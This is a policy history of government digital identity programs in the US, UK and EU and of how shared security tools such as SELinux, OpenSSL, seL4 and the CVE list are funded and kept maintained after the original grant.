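The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, took over Connect.Gov and asked vendors for information in April 2015, but never requested bids. Agencies were meant to begin trials that year. By May 2016, when SecureIDNews' *Feds revamping citizen identity project* (2016) asked whether Connect.Gov was dead, the government had published nothing about the trials and GSA's manager for the project had left. That month a GSA technology team announced it was taking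 the lead. By July GSA was planning its own platform from scratch, according to SecureIDNews' *GSA to build central identity hub as 18F takes over project* (2016).

The new platform became Login.gov, a government-run login that the next section covers with other state services. SecureIDNews' *Login.Gov replacing Connect.Gov* noted that it shut out ID.me. The government had spent years asking private websites to accept outside credentials, and then it issued its own. This removed the largest customer that private providers could have hoped for, and it must have been hard to tell a retailer to accept a risk that federal agencies had avoided. The decision did not prove that federation was a bad idea, since agencies may have moved slowly for ordinary bureaucratic reasons.

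### Was the money well spent?

NIST defended the pilots by arguing that they would teach the market something even if they failed. Megas and colleagues wrote that a struggling pilot had usually found a barrier that someone needed to remove. They also argued that only the government could bring rivals together. They cited a group of competing companies that said their work would lack neutrality and credibility without NIST's recognition and money. This is weak evidence because the group said so in a grant application.

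The program's influence on standards is easier to see. In 2016 NIST published drafts on trust frameworks, on measuring the strength of face and fingerprint checks, and on describing facts about a person so that other organisations could judge those facts. It also rewrote its digital identity guidelines and took comments publicly on GitHub, where reviewers raised 258 issues. The version published in June 2017 set separate requirements for identity proofing and authentication. This fixed much of the certification problem the pilots had reported two years earlier, although the president's order and changes in the market also prompted the revision.

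NIST was slow to measure results independently. In March 2017, almost five years after the first awards, it offered $750,000 for an outside assessment of five pilots from the 2016 round. It chose RTI, a research institute, and expected it to set baseline measurements with each team and write six reports, one for each project and one comparing them. The assessment would have been more useful in 2012, when NIST could have used the findings to choose between kinds of pilot. NIST's claims about the earlier projects relied heavily on what the recipients told it.

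NIST was also too optimistic. It estimated on the program's fifth anniversary, in April 2016, that adoption was "past the critical first inflection point", after which growth speeds up, citing the introduction of multi-factor login by Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon. But each company had added it to its own accounts, which is what NSTIC's designers had hoped to avoid. Megas and colleagues had warned the year before that people would gain little from swapping dozens of passwords for dozens of stronger logins.

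Grant, who had praised the progress in 2015, gave a very different verdict at a conference in 2021. The dream of getting a credential from any of dozens of providers and using it everywhere "hasn't taken hold", he said, and he did not expect it to soon. AFCEA's *Pioneer of Federated Identity Concept Urges Fed ID to Abandon the Dream* (2021) reports three of his reasons:

- The business case for consumer sites was never as strong as the program had thought "or maybe fantasized".
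- New technology had made authentication much easier, so companies could do it themselves and keep control of their brand and customers.
- The industries that had to agree on common rules had different incentives.

Paul Grassi, who had moved from NIST to Amazon, blamed the certification programs, which companies found burdensome and redundant with rules they already followed. He wanted something as simple as the UL safety mark on electrical goods. UL's mark works partly because shops such as Best Buy insist on it. Under NSTIC, no large website or agency required providers to have a trustmark.

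A reader's comment under the article raises a more basic objection, that federation adds a third party to the simple relationship between a customer and a business, and with it new questions about who is liable. The comment also argues that businesses need to know different things about the same person, so no provider can vouch for everything. ID.me fits this argument because it started by vouching for one fact that many shops cared about.

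Grant's verdict applies to an open market of interchangeable providers, not to every kind of federated login. Logging in with a Google or Facebook account works because each company already had hundreds of millions of users, and universities accept each other's logins because they already trust each other. NSTIC tried to build a system with neither advantage. Its most useful results were better guidelines, wider use of multi-factor login in universities and a few stronger companies, but a smaller program could probably have achieved most of them.

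### FIDO and passkeys

The technology that Grant said had made authentication easier came largely from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that PayPal, Lenovo and several smaller companies founded in 2012. Its best-known product is the passkey, which replaces a password:

1. When someone sets up a passkey, her phone or computer creates a pair of keys for that website, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one.
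2. When she logs in, the site sends the device a random number.
3. She unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and it signs the number with the private key.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

With passkeys, the site never holds a secret that thieves could steal. The device ties each key to the site's real address, so a fake site cannot trick the user into logging in to the real one. Apple, Google and other companies can copy a person's passkeys between her devices, so she does not lose them if she loses her phone.

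Passkeys avoided the adoption problem that stopped NSTIC. A website that adds them gets safer logins straight away, even if no other site does the same, just as an organisation can benefit from adopting SSH on its own. The website does not need to trust an outside provider or share its customers. Users do not need to sign up with anyone, because phone and browser makers build the software into their products.

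NSTIC had some links to this work. McDowell, the first chair of the steering group's council, later ran the FIDO Alliance. In 2016 NIST gave Yubico $2.3 million to supply students in Wisconsin and users of state services in Colorado with its small security keys, which follow a FIDO standard. NSTIC staff also promoted multi-factor login for years. NIST's identity guidelines, which federal agencies follow, now cover passkeys, as Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports.

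Private companies would very likely have built passkeys without the program. Google and Facebook introduced two-factor login in 2011, before NIST had funded any pilots. FIDO's founders had their own commercial reasons to replace passwords, and the Yubico grant paid for the use of a standard that already existed. Public money probably sped up adoption in a few places, and the guidelines make it easier for agencies to accept passkeys. If anything, FIDO helped end NSTIC's main idea by giving companies a good login that they could run themselves.

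In December 2024 the FIDO Alliance counted more than 15 billion online accounts that could use a passkey, but far fewer have one. The alliance now says passkeys are prevalent in businesses too, although Biometric Update reports that passwords persist there.

A passkey shows a site only that a login comes from the same device as before, or from one with a copy of its key. It cannot show the person's name, age or right to a benefit. Grant said in 2021 that logging in had become easy but checking identities remotely was still very difficult. A site that needs to know who someone is must still check for itself or rely on someone who has.

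## GOV.UK Verify and state-run logins, 2011 to 2026

Britain does not have a national identity card. Its last attempt to introduce one produced fewer than 15,000 cards before the government cancelled the scheme on civil liberties grounds, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026). In March 2011, a month before the White House published its strategy for trusted identities, British ministers approved a plan for people to prove who they were in the same way across all online government services. The resulting service, GOV.UK Verify, relied on private companies to check people's identities.

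Verify had a big advantage over the American program because the British government was the main relying party and paid for every successful check. The companies therefore did not have to persuade shops or banks to accept their credentials. Even so, Verify reached only a fraction of its intended users.

### How Verify worked

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds shared online services for the British government, began public trials of Verify in October 2014. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) describes how someone would use it, for example to claim a tax refund:

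1. She chose a company from a list that included Barclays, Experian and the Post Office.
2. The company asked for evidence, such as passport details. It checked them against government passport and driving licence records and its own data, such as credit histories.
3. If the evidence was good enough, the company gave her a login and confirmed her identity to the tax authority.
4. The tax authority looked for her in its own records and decided whether to let her in.
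5. The government paid the company for signing her up, and then a yearly fee for as long as her account stayed active.

At Verify's main level of assurance, people usually had to supply at least two pieces of evidence. The company also had to find signs of activity going back at least 180 days, such as credit card use or loan repayments. These checks suit people with bank accounts and credit histories, but probably work badly for many benefit claimants. The government had better records of claimants than any company, but did not let the companies check tax or benefit histories.

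### Forecasts and results

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, compared the program's forecasts with its position in February 2019.

| Measure | Forecast | Position in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services using Verify | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
| Sign-up attempts that succeeded | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million (revised estimate) |
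| Cost | £212 million, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | At least £154 million, 2011 to September 2018 |

The £154 million excludes what departments spent on adapting their own systems. The 48% success rate overstates how well Verify worked, because it ignores people who gave up before choosing a company, and because signing up did not guarantee access to a service. In 2018, 38% of people who tried to reach the driver licensing agency's services through Verify created an account. Of those, 8.3% gave details that did not match the agency's records, so about 35% of the people who tried could use the services.

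This matching problem is separate from checking identity. A company can establish that someone is John Smith, but the department still has to find the right John Smith in a database that may list him as "Smith J." with an old address. According to the 2026 National Audit Office report, Verify was not widely adopted because it never solved the whole process for departments.

Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, was Verify's biggest customer. About 70% of claimants tried to use Verify and 38% succeeded, while the Department for Work and Pensions had planned for 90%. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years checking the others manually. The agency that pays farm subsidies adopted Verify in 2014 but went back to its old registration process after farmers struggled with it.

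Other departments had little reason to join. GDS did not make Verify compulsory early on, and at least 11 of the 19 services offered another way to log in. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, kept its own login, partly because Verify could not handle businesses or accountants acting for clients. HMRC estimated that only 4% of its customers used Verify.

GDS later reviewed the 46 services it had expected to use Verify. It concluded that 18 had not yet moved online, six had closed, and 14 no longer needed to check identity. Even if GDS was right, it had counted services in its forecast without establishing that they would need Verify.

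The £217 million estimate of benefits is also doubtful. About two-thirds of it, £37 million a year, was money departments had supposedly saved by not building their own systems. The National Audit Office could not reproduce the estimate from the evidence it received.

### The pricing trap

GDS paid the companies an average of about £22 for each new check at the main level, and planned to charge each department £1.20 a year for every person who used its services through Verify. At those prices, one department's charges for a user would take more than 18 years to cover the cost of signing that user up, not counting the yearly fee that the company also received.

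GDS expected the price of a check to fall as more people signed up. But people would sign up only if they needed Verify to reach a service, and departments did not want to depend on a login that failed half the time. Sign-ups stayed low, and the average price was above £20 every year from 2013–14 to 2018–19.

Verify could not have broken even at those prices however many people used it, because each new user cost the government about £22 and brought in very little. Signing up 25 million people at that price would have cost £550 million, more than twice the program's four-year budget. The business case therefore needed far more users and a much lower price, and the lower price depended on having more users.

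GDS signed new contracts in October 2018 with a lower price that fell further as volumes rose. For Verify to break even by April 2020, the cost of a check had to fall by 95%, to roughly £1.10.

Departments were also slow to pay even the subsidised price. GDS had forecast £19 million of income for 2017–18, but the government billed departments and agencies only £1.3 million. HMRC paid £6.7 million over three years, while six other departments and agencies had paid none of the £2 million they owed. The Cabinet Office, the ministry responsible for GDS, said it got no response to its invoices. Two of the agencies said they had no record of receiving them, and one set had gone to the wrong address. The unpaid bills were small compared with the program's losses, but they suggest that neither side took the charges very seriously.

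### Why more than 20 reviews did not stop it

Internal and external bodies reviewed Verify more than 20 times. Take-up was clearly low by 2016, when about 660,000 people had signed up instead of the expected 1.4 million. But each new business case delayed the expected growth and kept the same final target. The 2015 and 2016 versions both forecast 25 million users for 2020, while the forecast for April 2018 fell from 12.4 million to 6.8 million. The actual number in April 2018 was 2.1 million.

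The benefits depended on reaching those numbers, so all five business cases for Verify and its predecessor concluded that the program was worth continuing. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office approved them. Some of the reviews were also part of GDS's efforts to fix the program and led to changes such as a simpler check at a lower level of assurance, which did not attract many more users.

In July 2018 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which monitors large government projects, said that successful delivery of Verify "appears to be unachievable". It recommended closing Verify as quickly as practicable, while taking into account that Universal Credit depended on it.

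Two tests with a deadline finally led to a decision. In May 2018 the Treasury and the Cabinet Office approved a "reset", on condition that GDS could show by June that its cheaper check was viable and that departments were committed to using Verify more widely. Of the three large departments and agencies that GDS asked, only Work and Pensions committed to keep using it. In October the government announced that it would stop funding Verify in March 2020. Earlier reviews might have had more effect with similar conditions.

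The National Audit Office found it hard to conclude that the repeated decisions to continue were sufficiently justified, and blamed optimism and unclear objectives. GDS disagreed, saying that "Verify is saving taxpayers money and is a world-leading project in its field" (Flood, 2019, *Government responds to highly critical GOV.UK Verify audit*). It said that such challenges were to be expected with new technology and that Verify was ready for the private sector to take over. The Department for Work and Pensions added that the £40 million figure for manual checks was based on the assumption that success rates would not improve. GDS's point about new technology was reasonable, and the auditors had agreed that the platform worked. But its claim to be saving money relied on a savings estimate that the auditors could not reproduce.

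### Handover and closure

Under the October 2018 plan, the companies would invest in Verify themselves from April 2020 and find private customers for it. Departments would probably buy checks directly from them at a market price. Nobody knew what that price would be, and departments told the auditors they would wait before committing.

Two of the seven companies, Royal Mail and CitizenSafe, left rather than accept the new terms. They had about 380,000 users, whose accounts would not transfer to the remaining companies. If those people signed up again, the government would have to pay for their checks a second time.

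Verify outlasted the 2020 deadline but did not become a lasting private service. It closed in 2023 with almost 10 million accounts and 27 services, according to the National Audit Office. The number of accounts was far higher than the 5.4 million users the auditors had projected for 2020, but well short of 25 million. The government had started building a replacement in 2021.

The rules for checking identity outlasted Verify. A guide to proving identity that dates from 2014 is still part of the British framework, and in 2021 the government published a trust framework for private identity providers, which a 2025 law gave a statutory basis. By June 2026 the official register listed 64 certified services from 47 providers, mostly serving employers, landlords and others that have to check people's status. Verify helped develop the standards and some of the providers, but legal requirements such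 as right-to-work checks probably explain more of the demand.

Private provision can work in other countries. In Norway, the banks' shared login, BankID, has become the national digital identity in practice, and a similar bank login is widely used in Sweden. In Denmark, the banks and the state run a login together. People in these countries already had a reason to use the login regularly, whereas a Verify user might need theirs only once a year, for a tax return.

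### GOV.UK One Login

GOV.UK One Login does the same basic job as Verify, but the government runs the accounts itself. Users prove their identity once, for example by scanning the chip in their passport with a phone, and can then use the same account for other services. They can also prove their identity in person at a Post Office.

By March 2026 One Login had proven over 15 million identities and connected 227 services, according to the minister's answer in *Electronic Government* (Murray, 2026). An older login, Government Gateway, also supported 227 services at its peak in 2011. The government began to withdraw those services from Gateway while it was developing Verify, and left Gateway to HMRC.

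HMRC remains the big test for One Login. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login for HMRC* (2026) reports that after three years of joint work, HMRC began sending some of its new users to One Login in February. Gateway had over 56 million active accounts in 2024–25, and plans for moving businesses and accountants to One Login are still unclear. The health service's login, which has more than 45 million registered users, is not linked to One Login.

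The forecasts for One Login were as optimistic as Verify's. Trendall (2023), in *One Login expected to cost £305m*, reported an official estimate of £1.75 billion in benefits, almost six times the cost. In Verify's 2016 business case, the forecast benefits were about four times the cost. Biometric Update's *One Login 3 years from completion* reports that One Login's estimated cost has since risen to £329 million, that the government allocated another £115 million for 2025–26, and that completion has slipped three years to 2028.

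In 2023 GDS identified five "extremely high" security risks in One Login. By 2025 it had reduced three to medium and one to high, but the fifth had not changed, according to Biometric Update's *One Login 18 steps short of complying with UK national cybersecurity framework*. Five of the 12 risks rated "high" had not changed either.

One Login also competes with the private market that the government spent years encouraging. Providers have asked the government to limit One Login's scope, and the National Audit Office warns that mixed messages about their role could discourage investment. In 2025 the government proposed issuing its own digital identity, then dropped the plan in July 2026.

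### Login.gov

GSA, the US agency that had taken over Connect.Gov, launched Login.gov in its place in April 2017. The service received about $187 million from a federal technology fund in 2021. It now has more than 180 million accounts and over 500 million sign-ins a year, at 54 agencies and states, according to the *Login.gov roadmap* (2026). Many of these accounts only let people sign in, so the account total can't be compared with One Login's 15 million proven identities.

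Login.gov's worst failure was in its identity checks. NIST's Identity Assurance Level 2 standard requires a person or software to compare the applicant with the photograph on their identity document. Login.gov checked the document but didn't make this comparison. In March 2023, the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards* found that officials had known about the problem and failed to tell the agencies paying for the service.

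According to GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), officials learned in 2020 that Login.gov did not meet the standard but went on charging for checks that were supposed to meet it. They billed agencies more than $10 million for these checks through May 2022, even though they had admitted the problem to customers that February. In MeriTalk's *GSA officials misled federal agencies on Login.gov compliance*, Sonny Hashmi, a senior GSA official, called the misrepresentations "completely unacceptable" and said that GSA had itself found them and referred them to the inspector general.

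Login.gov met the standard in October 2024, once it could compare a live selfie with an identity photo. Before then, agencies that needed the stronger check had to buy it elsewhere. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025) reports that federal agencies spent about $209 million on commercial services and $32.5 million on Login.gov in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, even though Login.gov had about three times as many users. The tax agency, for example, used ID.me, which had grown as a pilot in the trusted identities program. The figures do not show which service was cheaper, because the commercial checks were stronger and the vendors would not share detailed prices.

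Login.gov also had trouble with volume pricing, though in a different way from Verify. Its early prices fell from 30 cents a year per user for small agencies to 11 cents for the largest. But the main price list for 2021 to 2024 charged the highest rate to the agencies that could have brought in the most users. An agency with just under a million active users paid $37,000 a month, less than 4 cents each, while one with just under 11 million paid $2.3 million, about 21 cents each. Seven agencies told GAO that commercial services were better value. GSA changed the prices in 2024, and its *Login.gov Strengthens Service for the Public and Agency Partners* (2026) announced another reduction.

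Meeting the standard did not end fraud. In May 2025 GSA disclosed that fraudulent accounts had passed the stronger checks, Cruz Cain (2026) told Congress in *Identity Verification*. She also reported that GSA had still not agreed with its customers on deadlines for fixing their technical problems.

| | Verify | One Login | Login.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the accounts | Private companies | British government | US government |
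| Users | Almost 10 million accounts (2023) | Over 15 million proven identities (March 2026) | Over 180 million accounts (August 2026) |
| Services | 27 | 227 | Over 700 sites and services |
| Reported public money | At least £154 million by September 2018 | £329 million estimate, then £115 million allocated for 2025–26 | About $187 million in 2021, plus fees from agencies |
| Main problems | Failed sign-ups, high price per check | Rising cost, delays, security risks | False claims about its checks, fraud |

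State ownership solved Verify's problem of accounts disappearing when a company left, but honest testing was still needed. GSA sold a substandard check to other parts of the government for years.

The White House now requires agencies to offer Login.gov. The Office of Management and Budget's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), issued in August, gives them one year to do so on their most important public services and two years for the rest. An agency that cannot comply must explain why, and its head must personally certify the explanation. Agencies may keep commercial logins such as ID.me only where Login.gov cannot meet a need or where removing them would burden many users.

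The order cites a law that already required agencies to offer Login.gov. It adds deadlines, a list of websites and reports on how many people use each login, much like the monitoring that helped get .gov domains signed. It also tells GSA to explore accepting credentials from commercial providers, which would bring back part of the idea behind Connect.Gov.

### The EU's digital identity wallet

The European Union is combining funding with legal duties. A regulation that took effect in May 2024 requires each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores credentials, which are statements signed by an issuer such as a government or university. A shop or website can check the signature without asking the issuer's database, and the holder can prove she is over 18 without giving her date of birth.

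People do not have to use the wallet, but some organisations will have to accept it. This duty covers services that require electronic identification and fall into categories set by the regulation, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from RIA, Estonia's information system authority. Neither Verify nor the American pilots had a similar requirement. An unofficial tracker, eudiw.pages.dev's *eIDAS 2.0* (2026), gives December 2027 as the expected but unconfirmed date for banks, telecoms companies and very large online platforms.

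The EU also paid for pilots and gave member states shared specifications and software components. One pilot, POTENTIAL, tested wallets across several countries. Luxembourg's Ministry of Digitalisation (2025) reported that smaller states had benefited from the shared expertise but would need further EU support to keep pace. It also called for conformance tests, which check that every wallet follows the same rules.

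The deadline for the wallets is the end of December 2026, and some states will probably miss it. The European Commission was still finishing the main specification in late 2025, according to its *Letter to member states regarding funding calls 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency said in early 2026 that no country had a deployed or certified wallet, and that it did not expect a security standard by the end of the year.

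EU countries' progress on digital identity wallets varies widely. Latvia plans a first version for December with identification and electronic signatures, according to *EU Digital Identity Wallet* by VARAM, the ministry in charge. The Netherlands has signalled it will probably be late, Malta expects a wallet that is not fully functional, and Bulgaria had not started work on a state wallet, according to Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?*. Namirial rated 16 of the 27 states as at least likely to meet the deadline, seven as possible and four as unlikely. Its estimate may be generous because it sells identity services and has a commercial interest in wallets.

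If the acceptance duty does start in December 2027, few private organisations will be obliged to accept the first wallets during their first year or so. In that period, governments will have to give people other reasons to install one, such as easier access to public services.

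## Keeping shared security tools alive after the grant, 2000 to 2026

The EU has paid for shared software for its identity wallets, and someone will have to keep fixing it for as long as people use it. Some earlier security tools joined a larger project or found paying members, and others still depend on a single agency. A few had almost no maintenance funding, including OpenSSL, which encrypted much of the web's traffic in 2014.

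### SELinux

During the 1990s the NSA kept developing the Orange Book's idea of enforced labels with the contractor Secure Computing and the University of Utah. They tried it in a series of research operating systems that hardly anyone else used. The NSA then rebuilt the design for Linux and published Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux, in December 2000.

On an ordinary Linux system, a program can open any file that the account running it can open, and an attacker who takes over a web server gets the same access. SELinux gives every program and file a label, and a central policy lists which labels may interact. If the policy does not let the web server read the password file, an attacker who controls the server can't read it either, even if the server runs with administrator rights.

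In 2001 the NSA's developers presented SELinux to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Other groups had rival security designs, and Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over the kernel, did not want to pick one. He asked for connection points that any of them could use. Developers from several organisations built these, and SELinux became part of the official kernel in 2003. Red Hat turned it on by default in its business version of Linux in 2005, and Android has enforced it throughout the system since 2014.

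Once SELinux was part of the Linux kernel, other kernel developers did some of its maintenance at no cost to the project. By custom, a developer who changes an internal part of the kernel also fixes the kernel code that depends on it. Engineers at companies such as Red Hat and Microsoft have also helped to maintain SELinux, because their employers sell products that include it.

The NSA gave up some control in return. AppArmor, a simpler rival, uses the same connection points and is the default in Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. But outside engineers review changes to SELinux, which probably helped it keep its users after the Snowden documents damaged trust in the NSA. Few tools can follow this route, because it takes a healthy host project whose maintainers want the code.

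### Suricata and seL4

Suricata reads network traffic and compares it with thousands of rules that describe known attacks. The Department of Homeland Security and the US Navy paid to start it through a new nonprofit, the Open Information Security Foundation, which released the first stable version in 2010. At the time, the leading free tool of this kind, Snort, belonged to a single company.

The foundation now raises money from member companies, many of which build Suricata into their own products. Anyone can use the code free under a public licence, but a company that distributes a modified version must publish its changes. Companies that want to keep their changes private can get a different licence through membership. The foundation can offer this because contributors give it the necessary rights to their code. Membership is therefore partly a purchase, which a manager can justify more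 easily than a donation.

The kernel seL4 had a harder time finding money. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research center, finished a mathematical proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of code meet its specification. The Orange Book's top class had required only a verified design. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later paid for work that put seL4 in an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Hired attackers who controlled one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the rest.

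NICTA became part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which ended its support for the seL4 group in 2021. CSIRO regarded the technology as mature and was putting more of its research money into AI. Gernot Heiser, the group's leader, kept part of the group going at the University of New South Wales, and several of the proof specialists started a company, Proofcraft.

The seL4 Foundation, which the group had set up a year earlier, now brings together the companies and universities that use the kernel. The timing was lucky, because a neutral body already existed to look after the code when the public employer withdrew. But seL4 is expensive to maintain, because changing the code can mean changing the proof, and few people can do that work. People tend to write the new proofs that customers will pay for. The foundation can also lose members, as it did when Ghost, a self-driving car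 company that helped found it, closed in 2024.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that websites use to set up HTTPS connections. Volunteers started it in 1998 without a government grant, and by 2014 it was in the software that ran most web servers. In 2002 DARPA funded a one-off review that found serious flaws in it, but nobody paid for regular checking afterwards.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed, in a feature that lets two computers confirm that a connection is still open:

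1. One computer sends a short message, states its length, and asks for it back.
2. OpenSSL trusted the stated length without comparing it with the real one.
3. An attacker could send one byte and claim to have sent 64 kilobytes.
4. The server would reply with that byte and whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or the website's private key.

The attack left no trace in ordinary logs. An outside contributor had written the faulty code, and a team member had checked it and missed the mistake. The code had been in released versions for two years. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites were vulnerable.

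Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, wrote that month that donations came to about $2,000 a year and that one developer worked on the software full time. OpenSSL's foundation had never taken in $1 million in a year, and most of its income came from contracts for features customers wanted or for help with FIPS 140 certificates. Very little of that money paid anyone to look for mistakes in the existing code. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people. In the week after the disclosure, the public donated about $9,000.

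Large companies then acted quickly. The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and 13 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, $3.9 million in total. The money paid for two full-time developers and a security audit for OpenSSL, and supported other neglected tools such as OpenSSH, the most common implementation of the SSH protocol. These sums were small for such large companies, which suggests that the earlier problem was coordination more than cost.

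More money might not have prevented Heartbleed. Apple had far more than OpenSSL, yet two months earlier it had to fix a serious flaw in its own software for encrypted connections. But OpenSSL's single full-time developer could not properly review everything that others sent in, and the industry response did not reach every tool in the same position. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) cites the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a component of many business programs, and the back door that researchers found in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool. In the XZ Utils case, someone had spent about two years winning the trust of an overworked volunteer.

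### The CVE list

Security staff also know Heartbleed as CVE-2014-0160. The number comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, a public list of software flaws that MITRE, the government research contractor, started in 1999. Before then, companies that sold security tools each used their own names, so customers could not easily tell whether two warnings were about the same flaw. The program works in four steps:

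1. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to a numbering authority, which is often the company that makes the software.
2. The authority reserves a number and later publishes a short record of the flaw and the products it affects.
3. NIST, which runs a separate database, and other organisations add details such as a severity score.
4. Scanners, security alerts and software updates refer to the flaw by its number.

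The CVE list is useful because everyone uses the same one, but it depended on one American contract. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, paid MITRE under a contract worth $57.8 million, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months*. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the funding would run out the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that the agency used an option in the contract late that night, after an outcry from the industry. The extension lasted 11 months.

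Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later called the episode a "workflow issue" with contract paperwork and said the agency had never intended to stop paying, according to CPO Magazine. If he was right, a clerical delay nearly stopped a service that security teams worldwide rely on.

The scare led several groups to prepare alternatives:

- Members of the program's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to reduce its dependence on one government.
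- Luxembourg's computer incident center launched a decentralised numbering system, as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, launched its own system for identifying flaws, though it remains part of the CVE program.
- VulnCheck, a private company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the official supply stopped.

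These are useful as insurance. But if several lists competed for everyday use, they would bring back the confusion that CVE ended.

CISA's position has been firmer since then. At a conference in August 2025 its officials promised to keep funding the program, and the next month the agency rejected privatisation in its plan and committed to keeping the data free. In January 2026 the CVE board was told to expect "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that the program seemed to have moved to a protected line in the agency's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the program had previously competed for leftover money. The foundation is now reconsidering its plans.

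Outsiders still can't check how secure the funding is. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a source close to the program told CSO Online that it was "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The board mostly gives advice, while MITRE makes the final decisions and CISA pays.

Members of Congress have tried to give the program a firmer legal basis. Current law allows CISA to run it but does not specifically require it to, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*. The proposed amendment to the annual defense bill would have made several changes:

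| | Now | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | The US government, through CISA |
| Board | 24 seats, three of them CISA's | Up to 15 seats |
| Appointments | CISA has no power to appoint members | CISA's director appoints the rotating members, and can remove members only for cause |
| Money | Year to year | Available until spent, with foreign contributions allowed |

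Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to work at CISA, discussed the plan in a post for his employer, the security company runZero (2026). He liked the idea of a board with real authority, which he wants to use to improve the quality of the records. His main worry was that other countries might set up their own lists if the program officially became part of the US government. Some Europeans are already uneasy, and CSO Online reports talks about whether an EU law should refer to ENISA's numbers instead of CVE's.

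In August, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the amendment did not reach a House vote. CISA officials had warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt.

The CVE program will need to adapt, because AI is helping researchers find many more flaws. Its list gained more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the year. CISA published a plan to improve the records that month. According to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), experts were skeptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures that would show whether quality was improving. Secure funding keeps the list open but does not guarantee that its records are good enough to use.

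### The Open Technology Fund

The Open Technology Fund (OTF) is an American nonprofit that pays for tools to get around censorship and surveillance. It has supported Tor, which hides who is visiting a website, and the encryption used in the Signal messaging app. Congress funds OTF through the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees government-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America.

On 15 March 2025 the agency terminated OTF's grant, a day after President Trump issued an order to cut the agency back. OTF sued five days later. The agency then withdrew the termination and paid for March, but withheld about $2.1 million for the next three months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. In June federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered it to pay, citing the steady erosion of OTF's essential programs.

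The dispute resumed over the 2025 budget. In November the judge ordered the agency to hand over nearly $20 million. In March 2026 he ruled that withholding the money was unlawful and that OTF was entitled to $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026). In July, almost ten months after that fiscal year ended, both sides agreed that OTF had received its 2025 appropriation.

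OTF had a stronger legal position than the CVE program because Congress had set the money aside for it by law. That position let OTF recover the money, but only after more than a year of litigation, and a small software project may not survive that long without funding. OTF also funds many other groups, so a dispute over one grant can threaten tools that have nothing to do with the dispute.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

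Germany's economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay for work on free software that many other products depend on. In November 2024 the fund became an agency with several programs, including a fellowship for individual developers. By then it had received 500 applications worth €114 million and provided €23.5 million, about a fifth of that amount, according to heise online's *More than funding*. Heise online's *Budget 2025* reports that the German parliament's budget committee agreed to almost €29 million for the agency for 2025.

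The agency commissions specific work under contracts that start at €50,000 and run for six to 24 months. It first agrees the tasks and budget with the project, and outside experts review the plan. Each project then gets a manager at the agency, has light reporting duties and submits a final report, according to Interoperable Europe. Applicants do not have to invent a new feature to qualify. One contract paid for work on 122 known bugs in curl, a data transfer tool used in phones, cars and televisions. The agency also pays for improvements. On 2 December 2026 the FreeBSD Foundation announced another €464,160 to help FreeBSD, a free operating system, handle demanding business uses (Dickison, 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*).

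There is little evidence on whether this kind of funding works. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (Osborne, Sharratt and Foster, 2024) calls its effects "poorly understood". Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, has made the most careful attempt so far to measure them. She studied 12 code repositories from four early projects, including curl and PyPI, the main index of Python software. She used the history of 62 similar repositories that had not received the money to estimate what the funded ones would have done without it.

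The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the funding had no effect. The percentages come from her estimates on a logarithmic scale.

| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.04 |
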